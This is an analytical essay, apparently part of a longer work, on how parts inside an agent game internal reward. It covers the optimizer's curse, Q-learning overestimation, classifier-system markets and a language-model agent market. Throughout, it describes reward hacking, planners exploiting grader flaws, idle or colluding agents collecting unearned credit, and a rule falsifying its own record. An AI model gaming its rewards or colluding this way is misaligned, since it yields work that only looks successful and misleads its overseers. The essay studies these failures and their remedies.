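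Suppose the owner's reward correctly gives one point for each clean room. If the modules report accurately, the attic scores 0.25 and the other rooms 0.5 each, so the robot cleans the bedroom and kitchen and earns 2 points. But if the attic module keeps cleaning one patch by the door and counts every pass as new floor, it reports that it can finish the attic in an hour. The attic then scores 1.0, and the robot starts there. After that hour the attic is still dirty. The bedroom takes two more hours, and the battery runs out halfway through the kitchen. The robot earns 1 point, and no change to the reward would fix the fault, because the reward was already correct.

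Now suppose every module reports accurately, but the owner rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. The scheduler gives the attic all four hours. The robot earns the highest reward available but cleans only one room when it could have cleaned two.

| Clean rooms | Attic module misreports | Attic module reports accurately |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the attic only | 0 | 1 |
| Equal reward for every room | 1 | 2 |

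If the robot has both faults, it spends an hour on the attic patch and then stops, because no other room earns it anything. Repairing either fault gets one more room clean but leaves the other fault in place. An owner who counts only clean rooms cannot tell which fault remains.

Closing only the internal gap could sometimes make matters worse. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. They also show that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount can produce good results. They do not discuss conflict among parts, but when parts waste an agent's time, they accidentally limit its capability. This is a reason to correct a dangerously wrong objective before making the parts work together better.

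### The principal-agent model

Economists have long studied a similar problem in employment. A *principal*, such as an employer, pays an *agent*, such as a worker, according to measures that capture only some of what the principal wants. In 1991 Holmström and Milgrom showed that the worker then moves effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI. In their version, an AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, only some of which its evaluation covers. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's true objective, drives the system's behaviour. They conclude that unmeasured qualities receive too little effort and that the principal ends up worse off than it could be.

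But the size of the loss varies widely. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of effort between two equally valuable qualities, only one of which is measured. Each quality is worth the square root of the effort put into it, and the evaluation weights the measured one correctly. The ideal split is 50 and 50, for a total value of 14.1. With λ at 0.5, the split is 80 and 20, and the value falls only to 13.4. With λ at 0.9, the split is about 99 and 1, and the value falls to 10.9. Wang and Huang's description of reward hacking as a "structural equilibrium" therefore establishes that some loss will occur, but doesn't establish that it will be large.

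They also argue that evaluation falls behind as a system gains tools, because each interacting pair adds a quality to check. If every pair interacts, 10 tools produce at least 55 qualities and 20 tools produce at least 210. An agent that scores its 20 parts one at a time has the same problem, because it makes 20 checks and checks none of the 190 pairs.

The model can describe both gaps if we apply it twice, with the designer as principal to the whole agent and the agent as principal to its parts. It suits a subagent that plans and responds to incentives, but it suits Rule B less well because Rule B makes no effort and would not respond to larger rewards. Wang and Huang require only that behaviour look as if it maximises something, so the model might still apply to a population of rules under selection. But it has a single worker with a fixed budget, while inside an agent the budget shifts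 towards whichever parts score well.

The worker in the basic model also cannot alter the evaluation. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some threshold of capability, an AI system will start to degrade its evaluation rather than merely game it, but their formal analysis is only partial. Access to the evaluation may matter more than capability, since even a rule as simple as H59 could falsify its own record.

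## Parts that gain influence by overestimating their value

A part can gain control of an agent because an honest estimate of its value is too high, without forging its record the way H59 did. An agent that picks the part with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overestimated, an effect called regressional Goodhart. The more parts it compares, the larger the overestimate is likely to be.

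### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent compares n parts that are all worth exactly 0. Its estimates are *unbiased*, meaning that each is right on average, and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If F(v) is the probability that one estimate falls below v, the probability that all n fall below v is F(v)ⁿ. Writing f for the probability density of a single estimate, the highest of the n estimates has an average of

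E[highest] = ∫ v · n F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ f(v) dv.

| Parts compared | Average of the highest estimate | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse*. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that does not assume normal errors or equally good parts. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best part's estimate, and the winner's true value is no higher than the best part's. The winner's error is therefore at least as large as the best part's error. Since the best part's error averages zero, the winner's must average zero or more.

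The effect does not always lead to a bad choice. In the table, the agent loses nothing by picking the winner, because all the parts are equally good. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse is the agent's excessive optimism about what it picked. But if the agent picks the best-looking part at each stage of a plan and then uses those estimates to value the whole plan, it will overrate the plan.

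The curse weakens when the parts differ clearly in value. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with standard normal errors. According to their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), when Δ is 1, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 on average, and the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. When Δ is 3, the average excess falls to 0.07, and the agent picks the best option 98% of the time. Their original article reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

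The agent makes worse choices when it measures some parts less accurately than others. Suppose one part is worth 0.5 and the agent knows this exactly, while ten other parts are worth 0 and the agent's estimates of them have standard normal errors. At least one of the ten estimates will exceed 0.5 about 97.5% of the time, so the agent will almost never choose the only useful part.

A part can therefore benefit from being hard to measure. If ten parts are equally good but one is measured with errors three times as large as the rest, that part wins 31% of the contests instead of 10%. The working definition of internal reward hacking doesn't cover this advantage because it compares expected scores, which larger errors don't change. A part that produced few checkable results could gain influence this way without making a false claim.

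Errors that affect every part equally do no harm, because they leave the ranking unchanged. Ben-Haim reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler in which two options are equally good and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. If both estimates always have the same error, this falls to 50%, and the winning estimate is right on average.

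Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent already knows about parts of that kind. Suppose the true values of such parts vary around an average m with a standard deviation of τ, and the estimate has an error with a standard deviation of σ. If both are normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives

adjusted estimate = m + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (estimate − m).

The noisier the estimate, the closer it moves to the average. In the earlier example with one useful part, if m is 0 and τ is 0.5, the agent cuts each noisy estimate to a fifth of its size but leaves the exact one at 0.5. A noisy part then needs a raw estimate above 2.5 to win, and the chance that at least one of the ten has such an estimate is only 6%.

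Smith and Winkler show that choosing by such adjusted estimates eliminates the expected disappointment. But Ben-Haim asks where the agent would get the probability distributions this requires. An agent can work them out from its records if it has already used hundreds of similar parts, but it has to guess when judging a new kind of part.

### Maximisation bias and double Q-learning

In reinforcement learning the same effect goes by the name *maximisation bias*, and there an overestimate of one action can spread to others. *Q-learning*, a popular method, stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After the agent takes the action, receives a reward r and reaches a new situation s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards

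r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If we treat each action as a part, Q is the internal criterion. The maximum tends to select an action with an inflated estimate, and the update then treats that estimate as the value of being in s′. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes how the excess passes into Q(s, a), and from there into the values of the situations that lead to s.

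Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, tested this with roulette. His agent could place any of 170 different one-dollar bets or walk away. Almost every bet loses about five cents on average, so the agent should leave at once. After 100,000 rounds of updating every action, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. At the test's γ of 0.95, a bet would be worth that much only if it won more than a dollar on every spin forever. Reducing the size of the updates on a different schedule lowered the values to about $9.60, still far too high.

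The estimates for all the bets rose together because each bet returns the player to the table, and Q-learning sets the value of being at the table to the highest of its noisy estimates for the actions there. One lucky bet therefore raises the estimates for all the others. Walking away, the only sensible action, was also the only one unaffected by this error, because it ends the game and its value doesn't depend on a later estimate.

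Van Hasselt's remedy, *double Q-learning*, keeps two tables of estimates, A and B, and updates one at random after each step. To update A, the agent finds the next action with the highest estimate in A but uses B's estimate of that action's value. The two tables are updated from different experiences, so an action overestimated in A by luck is no more likely than any other to be overestimated in B. In the roulette test, this method approached the true values much faster than ordinary Q-learning.

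The double method's estimate can be too low. Suppose two actions are worth 0 and 1, and their estimates in tables A and B have standard normal errors. The higher estimate in one table averages 1.20, which is more than the better action is worth. The double method averages 0.76, because the better action has the higher estimate in A 76% of the time, and B's estimate of the chosen action is right on average. This is less than the better action is worth, but it is the average value the agent gets if it follows A. *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) proposes an estimate whose bias lies between those of the two methods.

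In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) asked whether the overestimation bias matters in larger systems. They first showed that it can occur without random rewards. They took ten actions with identical true values and fitted a curve to each action's exact values at a few points. Between those points, each curve was wrong in a different way, so the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves, which could match every known point, made larger errors elsewhere and so produced larger overestimates.

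They then studied DQN, a system that combines Q-learning with a neural network, on Atari video games. In some games DQN greatly overestimated the value of its own play, and in the two most extreme cases its scores dropped as the overestimation began. The researchers changed one step so that the current network chose the next action and an older copy of the network estimated that action's value. The estimates came much closer to the truth, and scores rose in several games. But the copy is not fully independent of the current network, and *Deep Double Q-learning* describes this method as removing only part of the bias.

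A second evaluation protects an agent from overestimating a part that scored well by luck, but not from overestimating one that biases both evaluations in the same way. If the mail assistant split its records at random into two halves, Rule B would score about 0.95 in each, because the assistant's owner rarely objects to holding replies. The assistant would still give Rule B most of the requests.

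### Rules that are right in only some situations

An accurate average over different situations can also overestimate a part's value in some of them. Researchers met this problem in *learning classifier systems*, which the computer scientist John Holland introduced in 1976. These programs contain a population of if-then rules. A *genetic algorithm* copies successful rules with small changes and deletes unsuccessful ones. In many versions, each rule has a *strength* based on the payoff it usually receives, and the rules that match the current situation use their strengths to bid for the right to act.

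Suppose states A and B are equally common. Rule G takes action 1 in both states, while a second rule takes action 2 only in state B.

| Rule | Payoff in A | Payoff in B | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| G: always take action 1 | 1000 | 0 | 500 |
| Correct rule for B: take action 2 | does not apply | 300 | 300 |

In state B, Rule G outbids the correct rule and earns nothing. The system averages 500, although it would average 650 if G acted only in A. More experience would not help, because G does earn 500 on average and its strength is an overestimate only in state B. Researchers call a rule like this a *strong overgeneral*.

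Giving the correct rule more chances makes G stronger. If G handled only half of the B cases, it would make fewer mistakes and its average payoff would rise to 667. Even a correct rule that earned 600 in B would lose most of those cases to G, because whenever it took over, G's average would climb above 600 and G would start winning again. If each rule's strength tracked its average payoff and the stronger rule always won, G would end up handling two-thirds of the B cases.

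By the working definition, G is not hacking its criterion, because it could raise its strength to 650 by taking the correct action in B. The criterion is at fault because it lets a rule use credit from one state to gain control in another.

According to *Strength or Accuracy?*, an analysis of how classifier systems judge their rules, strong overgenerals depend on what it calls biased reward functions. The reward function in the example is biased because a correct action earns a reward of 1000 in one state and only 300 in the other. If the reward were 1000 in both, the correct rule would easily outbid G. But the paper shows that any non-trivial task with several steps has this kind of bias in its long-run values, so a designer can't avoid the problem by making all the final rewards equal.

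In XCS, a classifier system Stewart Wilson published in 1995, each rule predicts the payoff it will receive. A rule's *fitness*, which determines how often the genetic algorithm copies it, depends on how accurate its predictions are instead of how large its payoff is. Rule G predicts 500 and is wrong by 500 every time. A rule that takes action 1 only in A predicts 1000, one that takes action 1 only in B predicts 0, and the correct rule for B predicts 300. These three predictions are correct, so all three rules are fitter than G.

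To choose an action, XCS scores each one by averaging the predictions of the rules that recommend it, giving more weight to fitter rules. Suppose in state B the two rules recommending action 1 are G, with a weight of 0.02, and the accurate rule that predicts 0, with a weight of 0.98. XCS then scores action 1 at 10 and action 2 at 300, so it takes action 2.

Strength had determined both which rules survived and which ones acted. In XCS, accuracy determines which rules survive, and predicted payoff helps determine which ones act. A rule can survive by correctly predicting that an action will fail, without causing the system to take that action.

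Wilson's idea partly revived an older one. According to Bull's *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014), the first working system, which Holland and Judith Reitman presented in 1978, sharply reduced the predicted payoff of rules that had overestimated it. Holland's later design dropped this check and judged rules by the credit they accumulated on average. Bull considers this perhaps the most significant difference between the two designs.

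Judging rules by accuracy has a drawback when payoffs are noisy, because even the best available rule then predicts badly. Bull reports that Wilson's earlier system, ZCS, which rates rules by payoff, has outperformed XCS in some noisy tasks.

In *ZCS Redux* (2002), Bull and Hurst argue that a payoff criterion can also avoid overgeneral rules if rules have to share their payoffs. They modelled a population of 400 rules facing two situations. One general rule took an action that paid 3000 in the first situation but only 8 in the second, so it averaged 1504. The correct rule for the second situation earned 1000. Based on these averages, the general rule should have taken over the second situation.

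ZCS prevents this by dividing each payoff among all the rules that recommended the action. In the model, rules that could earn the 3000 payoff multiplied until each one's share was no larger than what rules earned elsewhere. The general rule lost its advantage and disappeared, and the remaining population gave the best action in both situations on average.

But when Bull and Hurst raised the payoff of 8 to 800, the outcome depended on how quickly rules updated their fitness. With a learning rate of 0.2, the correct rules won. With a rate of 0.8, which gives much more weight to the latest payoff, the general rule kept a larger share of the population than any correct rule for the second situation.

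### Searching for a grader's mistakes

An agent may have one part that proposes plans and another that grades them. A better planner can also find more of the grader's mistakes. Suppose one plan in 10,000 has a flaw that makes the grader give a worthless plan 10, while sound plans never get more than 5. A planner that tries 100 plans at random has about a 1% chance of finding a flawed one. A planner that tries 100,000 will almost certainly find one, and the agent will carry it out. A controller trained inside a model of the game Doom found a flaw of this kind in the model and learned to stop the monsters from firing.

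Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a series of posts in 2022 that designers should not build agents whose planner aims for a high grade. Such a planner works against the grader, which then has to be reliable on every plan the planner can think of. This gets harder as the planner becomes more capable. In *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans*, Turner imagines two versions of a son whose mother wants him to work hard. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about how highly his effort would be rated. If both discovered a way to get a high rating without working, only the second would have a reason to use it.

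Turner concludes that an agent should care about the outcome itself. Such an agent could tolerate some flaws in its own judgement, because it would not be looking for them. It would also have a reason to avoid a line of thought that it foresaw would fool it into choosing a bad plan.

Critics can reply that any agent that compares plans has to evaluate them. The hard-working son still needs to choose between ways of studying. If he considers thousands and picks the one that looks best, he is likely to overrate it, however sincerely he wants to work.

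Both arguments are sound because they concern different mechanisms. A planner with a better aim no longer looks for errors on purpose, which removes gaming by planning. But it can still find errors by accident when it compares a great many plans, which is gaming by selection, so limiting the search or adjusting high grades downwards would still help. Turner's proposal also depends on whether training can produce the first son and not the second.

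Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built an agent with an internal grader and showed what happens when the grader is poor. The agent moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. A simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 each time it reached a green square, and it received a penalty of 0.045 for each step forward. The agent stored the caregiver's rewards and used them to train a neural network, the *internal reward model*, to predict the caregiver's rewards. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left, and the agent kept learning from the model's predicted rewards.

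After the caregiver left, an agent with a well-trained model kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. An agent without a model quickly stopped, because moving now brought only penalties. With a model trained on one-twelfth as much data, the agent reached fewer goals while its internal reward rose. This model gave inconsistent rewards, and the agent had learned to move in loops that earned internal reward without reaching the square.

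Training reinforced whatever behaviour the model overestimated the value of, so the gaming arose through selection among behaviours, without anything in the agent trying to deceive the model. The experiment used a toy world and reported only one level of undertraining, so it does not show how accurate a grader needs to be. In the same setting, though, each doubling of the number of rewards in the training data cut the model's average squared error about tenfold.

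An accurate internal grader was also useful. Some agents trained with one obstacle and then moved to grids with five, where the caregiver gave no rewards. Those that kept learning from the internal model did better than those that stopped learning, and their results did not differ significantly from those of agents that still received the caregiver's rewards.

### When overestimates correct themselves

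The looping agent could not discover its mistake because its rewards for reaching goals now came only from the faulty model. An overestimate usually shrinks when the agent uses the part and observes a real result. Suppose a part worth 0 has an estimate of 2.5, and each use moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the result. On average, the estimate falls below 0.5 after 16 uses. Underestimates last longer, because an agent that thinks a part is poor stops using it and never sees the results that would correct the estimate.

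Some learning algorithms take advantage of this difference by adding a bonus to the value of uncertain actions, so that the agent tries them and learns what they are worth. Van Hasselt and colleagues warn against confusing this deliberate optimism with the overestimates in Q-learning. These overestimates arise after the agent has updated its estimates, when it appears to know the values already, and they can slow learning.

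Correction also depends on the agent's error signal being zero when its estimate is right and negative when the estimate is too high. Many neuroscientists think dopamine carries such a signal in the brain. In the simplest version, the *prediction error* is δ = r − V, where r is the reward received and V is the reward expected. Each experience changes V by a fraction of δ, so V rises until it equals r.

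In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, published in 2004, the neuroscientist David Redish proposed that addictive drugs interfere with this process. A drug such as cocaine raises dopamine directly, by an amount D that no expectation can cancel. For a single step, his prediction error becomes

δ = max(r − V + D, D).

The error never falls below D, so V rises with every dose. Suppose r is 2, D is 1, V starts at 0, and each dose changes V by a tenth of δ. If D were just an additional reward, V would level off at 3. In Redish's model, V keeps rising past 3 by 0.1 per dose. After 91 doses, it exceeds the value of a competing natural reward worth 10. If we treat the habit of taking the drug as a part, its internal criterion grows without limit while its benefit stays the same.

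Redish's model predicts that cocaine should not produce *blocking*, a standard result in the study of learning. If an animal already knows that a tone predicts food, and a light then starts to appear with the tone, the animal learns little about the light. The tone already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from. If cocaine always produces a positive error, an animal should learn about the light even when the tone already predicts the drug.

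Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this prediction in 2007 with rats that gave themselves cocaine by poking their noses into a hole. During the first five sessions, one group heard a tone with each injection and the other did not. Both groups then had five sessions in which each injection came with the tone and a light. Afterwards, only the rats that had not heard the tone in the first five sessions would press a lever to turn on the light. The tone had blocked learning about the light, contrary to Redish's prediction.

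Later experiments gave the idea some support. Jaffe and colleagues reported in 2014 that blocking was absent in rats that responded strongly for nicotine, which suggests that the model may fit some animals or drugs better than others. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues tested the mechanism without a drug by artificially activating rats' dopamine neurons when an expected sugar reward arrived. The rats then learned about a cue that blocking would normally have made them ignore. An artificial dopamine signal can therefore sustain learning after a reward becomes predictable, but the 2007 result is evidence against Redish's claim that cocaine always does so.

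## Parts that collect credit for work they did not do

Eurisko's rule H59 gained worth by adding its name to other rules' discoveries. A part can also collect unearned credit without falsifying anything. If the agent rewards every part that was active when a success arrived, a part only has to be active at the right moment. This is easiest in long tasks, where many parts act in turn and the only reward comes at the end. One family of designs addresses the problem by making each part buy its turn from the part before it.

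### The bucket brigade

John Holland devised what was probably the first of these markets, the *bucket brigade*, for his learning classifier systems. Each if-then rule holds a sum of money, its strength, which serves as the internal criterion. In simplified form, the program repeats four steps:

1. Every rule whose condition matches the current situation bids for the right to act, and rules with more money bid more.
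2. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it.
3. Any reward from outside goes to the rule that is acting when the reward arrives.
4. The program deletes rules that have run out of money and gives each replacement a starting sum.

A rule that wins with a bid of b therefore changes its wealth by

(external reward) + (next winner's bid) − b.

The first rule in a chain never receives the external reward. It earns money only if it creates a situation that another rule will pay to act in, so credit passes back along the chain one link at a time.

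The process can be slow. Suppose rules A, B and C always act in that order, C's action brings a reward of 10, and each rule bids a tenth of its money. If all three start with nothing, A receives its first payment in the third run. C reaches 90% of its final wealth after 22 runs, but A takes 52. In the end, each rule bids 10 and takes in 10, so none makes a profit.

### Why an idle part loses money

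Useful parts do make a profit while the bids are still below that level. Suppose A, B and C now bid 4, 6 and 8. A pays its 4 to the program that runs the auction, because no part acted before it, and receives 6 from B. B receives 8 from C, and C receives the reward of 10, so each part gains 2.

We now add a part D whose condition matches only once, just after A has acted. D outbids B with a bid of 6.5, pays A that amount and does nothing else. B then acts as before and pays D 6.

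| Part | Pays | Receives | Gain in the market | Gain if all who acted share the reward equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| D | 6.5 | 6 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2.5 |
| C | 8 | 10 | 2 | 2.5 |

D can't avoid the loss by bidding less, because B wins against any bid below 6. An idle part loses money because it must outbid the best buyer and then resell exactly what it bought. A harmful part loses more. If D undid A's work, A would have to act again and would pay D only 4, so D would lose 2.5.

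If D starts with 10 units of money, the idle version runs out after 20 runs. If the reward were shared equally, it would collect 50 units over those runs, and A, B and C would each receive 2.5 per run instead of 3.33 without D.

D has a better opportunity if the reward arrives late. Suppose C finishes the job but the 10 units arrive one step later. D could then pay C 9 units for control, wait, and collect the 10. Competition limits this profit, since a second idle part could offer 9.5, but the bucket brigade doesn't prevent it.

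### Conserved money and strict ownership

Unlike the simple scheme above, Holland's systems also let many rules be active at once, and these rules usually shared the reward. Any rule could therefore profit by being active when the reward arrived, even if its action harmed the system. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) call this a *tragedy of the commons*, the economists' term for the ruin of a shared resource that each user gains by overusing.

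Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber point out in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* that Holland's scheme also failed to conserve money. For example, if a program credited each seller with 1 unit more than the buyer paid, two rules that only handed control back and forth would each gain 1 unit per round without any reward from outside.

Eric Baum, a computer scientist, designed the *Hayek machine* to close such loopholes. He named it after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people coordinate using knowledge that no central authority could collect. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum (1996) claimed that a new part could enter this market only if its expected usefulness was higher than that of its direct competitors. In the later version that Baum and Igor Durdanovic tested, each part is a small computer program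 that estimates the value of the situation it would produce and bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.

Three rules govern the trades, and each blocks a different exploit. *Conservation of money* means that one part receives whatever another pays, so parts can't grow rich by trading in circles. *Ownership* means that the program auctions the whole task to one part at a time. Only the owner can act, collect the reward or sell, so D can't claim a share just for being present. *Voluntary trade* means that an owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. In the late-reward case, C could keep the finished job by bidding 10, and D would get nothing.

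Conserving money isn't enough unless each part's money is also protected from the others. Jürgen Schmidhuber's PSALM3, a design from 1987, conserved money but let its parts take actions that transferred it. As Kwee and colleagues point out, a part could steal money from others and spend it on something that did not help the system.

With all three rules in force, the parts' combined gain is the external reward minus the first bid and any taxes. In the example it is 6, with or without D. Baum and Durdanovic conclude that if the other parts make only profitable trades, a new part can earn money only by increasing the total the outside world pays. The two expect this condition to hold in the long run, because parts that trade at a loss eventually go broke. They list Eurisko among the systems that lack property rights.

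They tested the design on a puzzle called Blocks World. The program sees a stack of coloured blocks and has to build a matching stack by moving blocks among three other positions. It receives a reward only if a part declares the job done and the copy is correct. The parts began as random code, with access to a function that counts correctly placed blocks. The market learned to copy nearly all stacks of 100 blocks and, in its best run, almost 90% of stacks of 200. The other learning methods they tried copied stacks of at most eight blocks, even with the same function. Hundreds of parts acted in sequence, and most bid more when more blocks were in place, so the bids tracked progress even though the program was rewarded only for a finished copy.

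Whenever Baum and Durdanovic broke their rule that money must be conserved, the parts ended up creating money without solving the puzzles. When money drained out of the system too fast, the population collapsed into essentially random programs.

To violate property rights, they chose each winner at random, with a probability proportional to its bid. Wilson's ZCS, the classifier system whose shared payoffs can limit overgeneral rules, also chooses winners this way. Under this rule, the market never solved a puzzle of more than six blocks. The worked example suggests one reason. If D bids only 2.5 against B's 6, it wins 29% of the time, pays A 2.5 and resells to B for 6. D makes about 1 unit per run on average, all of it at A's expense. But the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because random choice would also disrupt a long chain in which every part did useful work.

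### An attempt to rebuild the machine

In 2001 Kwee and colleagues rebuilt Hayek4, a later version whose parts are rules for rewriting strings of symbols. They found it difficult to reproduce and wrote that making it stable "still seems to remain an art". They first installed five rules that, according to Baum and Durdanovic, could together solve Blocks World puzzles of any size. With these rules, the market reached stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 puzzles. But when it had to find its own rules, it typically reached stacks of five blocks and then stopped improving.

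An intermediate test points to a possible cause. Kwee and colleagues kept the five working rules but let parts create new ones, and progress became much slower. In this design, a newcomer automatically bids slightly more than its rivals, so it always wins its first auction. The researchers think newcomers probably kept interrupting rules that already worked. Bad newcomers eventually go bankrupt in such a market, but each can spoil some tasks first. Their version also differed from the original in several ways, including a fixed reward and only one rule per part, so its failure on larger stacks does not refute the earlier results.

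The rebuilt machine solved a small maze in which two places looked identical but required opposite moves. The parts could store one bit of memory, and after about 1,000 attempts they had learned to use it to tell the two places apart. The population had grown to 1,000 or more and then shrunk to eight, and all the bids had risen to 100, the size of the reward.

The solution contained an unnecessary step. One rule for moving north worked only when the memory bit was 1, so another part sometimes had to set the bit first. A north rule that ignored the memory would have made that part redundant. An unnecessary part can almost break even in a settled market like this one, where every bid was 100 and each part received as much as it paid, minus a small tax on computing time.

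### A market of language models

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies the same payment rule to language models. Every agent in its market is a copy of one model with fixed weights. The copies differ only in their prompts, which specify when they wake up and what they do. The highest bidder among the agents that wake up takes the next step and pays the previous winner.

The first time a new agent becomes active, it bids a small random amount more than its highest-bidding rival, and its bid stays fixed from then on. The newcomer therefore gets at least one trial, after which it must earn enough to avoid bankruptcy. Every agent pays rent from time to time, and the program deletes agents that go bankrupt. If this happens during a training task, the program restores the surviving agents' wealth and runs the task again. Replacements are usually variations on the richest agent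 or amended versions of failed ones.

Qi and colleagues also tried letting the model set its own bids, giving every agent the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth, as Holland had done, but frozen bids worked best. They see this as consistent with Baum's earlier finding that adjustable bids can produce speculative bubbles. Freezing bids also removes one way for an agent to manipulate the market, because the agent can't change its bid in response to others.

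The newcomer rule lets an agent stay idle at little cost. If an idle agent entered the worked example with a bid of 6.1, just above B's 6, it would lose only 0.1 each time it won. If it started with 10 units of money, it could last 100 tasks, the number Qi and colleagues used to train their agents on mathematics. Adding a rent of 0.5 per task would bankrupt it after 17 tasks. But useful agents pay rent too, and in the mathematics experiment a tenfold increase in rent lowered average accuracy by about two percentage points.

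That experiment used MATH, a collection of competition problems. Each market agent had a narrow role, such as planning or checking, and could write only a short passage at a time. A population of these agents built on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, improved from 15.9% to an average of 43.9%, with 57.0% in the best run. A single agent using the same model without the market's restrictions scores 51.9%, which is higher than the market's average.

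The researchers also removed pieces of the system in a test on financial questions, where each specialist agent could use only one of four research tools.

| Version | Average accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with all the tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without variations on successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without amended versions of failing agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

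The auctions raised the score by an average of 4.5 percentage points, which is less than one question on the 20-question test set. Removing either source of new agents lowered the score by much more. The results are therefore better evidence for the way the system creates new agents than for using auctions to decide who acts.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether an agent with access to all four tools would take over the market. The number of copies of this generalist rose around the eleventh and twelfth training tasks but soon fell back to one, while some groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents. The researchers attribute this difference to the prompts. The generalist's prompt accumulated broad warnings, while a specialist's became more exact about one kind of mistake, such as confusing two fiscal years.

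The test covers only takeover by an agent that can do everything, so it doesn't show what would happen to an agent that was good at getting paid. Each agent also makes the same bid in every situation, so an overgeneral rule could still outbid a better specialist in the cases the rule gets wrong.

### Overbidding and collusion

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi and colleagues prove that a "malicious" agent will eventually go bankrupt, where malicious means that its bid exceeds its expected income in every recurring situation where it can act. The proof covers D, which pays more than it gets back, but not an agent that does harm at a profit. The paper includes no experiment with agents that game the market or collude.

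They concede that collusion is harder to eliminate. Payments within a group cancel out, so the group survives as long as it doesn't lose money to outsiders. In the worked example, A gains 2.5 and D loses 0.5, which leaves the pair with 2, the same amount A earned alone. If A could hand 0.5 back to D after each run, D would never run out of money. Rent would make the arrangement more expensive, because A, the only useful part of the pair, would have to earn enough to pay it for both. If A did, D could stay in the market indefinitely.

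Buyers could also collude to keep prices down. If B and every rival able to do B's job agreed to bid 1 instead of 6, A would pay 4, receive 1 and soon go broke despite doing essential work. Voluntary sale wouldn't protect A, because A can't finish the job itself and has no use for it half done. Frozen bids offer some protection, because agents already in the market can't lower theirs. A newcomer outside the group would also outbid its members, but only slightly.

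### What the payments leave out

Even if no part cheats, a market passes on whatever reward it receives, including reward for the wrong thing. Suppose the mail assistant ran an auction and paid 10 units each time the owner let an action stand. Rule B's holding replies would earn 9.5 on average, and Rule A's offers of a time would earn 8. Rule B could then outbid Rule A for every request, although its replies seldom lead to a meeting. If the assistant instead paid 10 units for each meeting that took place, Rule A would earn 8 on average and Rule B only 3, so the same market rules would favour the better part.

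A flawed reward can also destroy a chain of useful parts. If a new part, E, can produce a worthless result that the grader scores as a finished job, it can bid 5 at the start, outbid A and collect the full 10. A, B and C then have no income, and rent bankrupts them. This happens without theft or any violation of property rights. Baum and Durdanovic expect the surviving parts to be those that work with others to extract money from the world, and E meets that standard without partners. Qi and colleagues prove that rewarding only the final outcome can be enough, but they assume that this reward is aligned with the task.

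An honest checker can also make a loss. Suppose it inspects B's work before C acts. To get its turn it has to outbid C, so it pays B 8.5. If it finds no mistake, the work is unchanged and C pays it 8, so it loses 0.5, as D did. It can make a profit only if later parts pay more for checked work, which requires that they can distinguish it from unchecked work and that the final reward depends on the difference.

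In Qi and colleagues' experiment on scientific questions, some later solutions used no separate checkers. An early successful solution took ten steps, three of them by checkers. A later one took three steps and used no checker, although checkers were still in the population. By then, the agent that worked out the answers had gained its own checks through changes to its prompt. The short solution received full marks, so leaving out the checkers looks like a real saving. But if a grader overlooked the errors that checkers catch, the same payments would push out checkers that were still needed.

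Another gap appears when work carries over from one task to the next. In Qi and colleagues' Cloudcast experiment, agents repeatedly edited a program to reduce the cost of sending data between computing centres. Each round started from the last version that had passed verification, but the first agent in a new round paid the auction program rather than the agent that had finished the previous round. An agent would therefore lose no money if its edit improved the current score but made later rounds harder. Qi and colleagues don't report such an edit, but under the Hayek machine's principle the unfinished program should have had an owner between rounds.

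Strict ownership also requires parts to take turns. If they must work at the same time, a designer needs another way to divide credit, such as a difference reward, which compares the result with what would have happened without a given part.

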